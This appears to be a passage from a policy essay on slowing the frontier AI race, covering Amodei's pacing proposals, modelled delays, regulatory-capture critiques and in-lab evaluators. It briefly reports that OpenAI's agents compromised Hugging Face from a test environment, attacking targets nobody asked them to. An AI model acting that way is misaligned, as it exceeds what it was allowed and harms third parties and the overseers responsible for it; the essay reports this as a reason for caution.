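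The US government raised the same doubt about rivals abroad. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury's objection: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If that is true, a pause by American companies would remove only part of the danger. But the objection is a prediction about China, which statements by American companies cannot confirm or refute.

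### How much time the proposals would buy

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes that companies take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm that they have. Its three steps are for each company to admit independent evaluators, for companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and limits to the rate of progress, and for governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, since the other two require the consent of others.

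In the essay, Amodei argues that researchers would have learned little from a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks. He thinks they can learn a great deal from today's models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His view matches the case in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* where more advanced systems make safety research more productive.

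The value of the extra time depends on how fast the risk would fall, which Amodei does not estimate. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, a risk of 20% would fall to about 16% in two years. If research removes 70% a year, the rate Bostrom assumed for the first few months after superintelligence becomes possible, the risk would fall to less than 2%.

In November, Amodei named five elements of a possible law (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026): risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI improves AI, and pacing. He considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, and The Straits Times reported that this could grow (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to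 put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). According to Parekh (*AI*, 2026), Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

These waits would delay superintelligence by much less than a year. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added them to the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers continue to work with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of AI models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits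 would then add only twelve weeks, even if each delayed the next generation by the full 14 days.

Anthropic's pledge sets a fixed wait of two weeks. This also differs from pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's sense, because the wait ends whether or not researchers have learned anything. It could become pacing if evaluators were able to extend it until they were satisfied.

Anthropic's restraint is at least visible, and postponing a training run is a greater sacrifice than giving a signature, though perhaps not a large one. Parekh notes that the company's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but a rise would be surprising if investors thought Anthropic was giving up an important lead. It is not yet clear whether competitors will also wait.

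A law would make their response less important, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes US legislation as largely stalled. That could change in January 2027, when the Democrats take control of Congress.

### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Some critics think the companies want rules because these would protect their position. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, days before its June call for a pause. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the November essay as a request that the government impose Amodei's own rules on every frontier company, and reports that it was coldly received outside Anthropic. Amodei acknowledges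 that critics have long accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a firm shapes regulation to its own advantage.

The suspicion is reasonable, since a leader gains if everyone slows down equally and its lead becomes permanent. In his September essay, Amodei even counts it as an advantage that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". But a selfish motive does not make pacing useless. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit and still pace when the danger is large enough.

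It matters more which companies a rule slows down. In their model, the leader holds back at the threshold while the follower catches up. Anthropic's 14-day wait, as Häggström quotes it, applies only to models that advance the frontier. A similar rule for the whole industry would let followers catch up, and the leader would lose part of its advantage. Compulsory audits would widen the gap if they cost every company about the same, because the expense would be a heavier burden on a small company. The criticism therefore concerns the gap between leader and follower, which some parts of a proposal could narrow and others widen.

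### OpenAI's pause

Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents compromised Hugging Face. The agents did the damage from a test environment. This contradicts the 2022 model and Fudenberg and Koh's version with hidden capability, which both assume that a technology is harmless until somebody deploys it. Waiting to deploy is therefore not enough to stay safe, and a firm may also have to stop training or testing.

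The pause provides little evidence about how rivals respond. It was partial, and OpenAI was reacting to a failure of its own systems, which competitors could regard as OpenAI's problem.

Amodei argued that they should not, and that every frontier company should act as though the accident had happened to it. The September essay gives two reasons for slowing down, the accident and the fact that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development. Tan predicts that a warning shot will not slow a race, but only if the accident makes a disaster look worse, not more likely. His argument does not contradict that prediction, because Amodei also took this accident as a sign that a disaster was more likely, since the agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

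### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Independent evaluators could affect the detection lag, which is the time before rivals notice that a company is racing. A long enough lag can make pacing impossible. Amodei calls the evaluators the key step for making any commitment verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators' task is to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge both its finished models and how it trains them.

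Anthropic has committed to giving the evaluators the kind of continuing access its employees have. Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with the evaluators, and that a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

Letting an evaluator see a new model on the day it finishes training shortens the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's sense only if rivals then learn of the model sooner. If evaluators publish months later, or rivals see only part of the findings, a company could still build up a lead in secret. The arrangements are designed mainly to reveal unsafe practices and broken promises, but a rival deciding whether to keep pacing also needs to know how capable the hidden model is. Companies may hesitate to let evaluators reveal that, since it is also commercially valuable. A developer that admits no evaluators, whether in China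 or elsewhere, can keep its lag as long as before.
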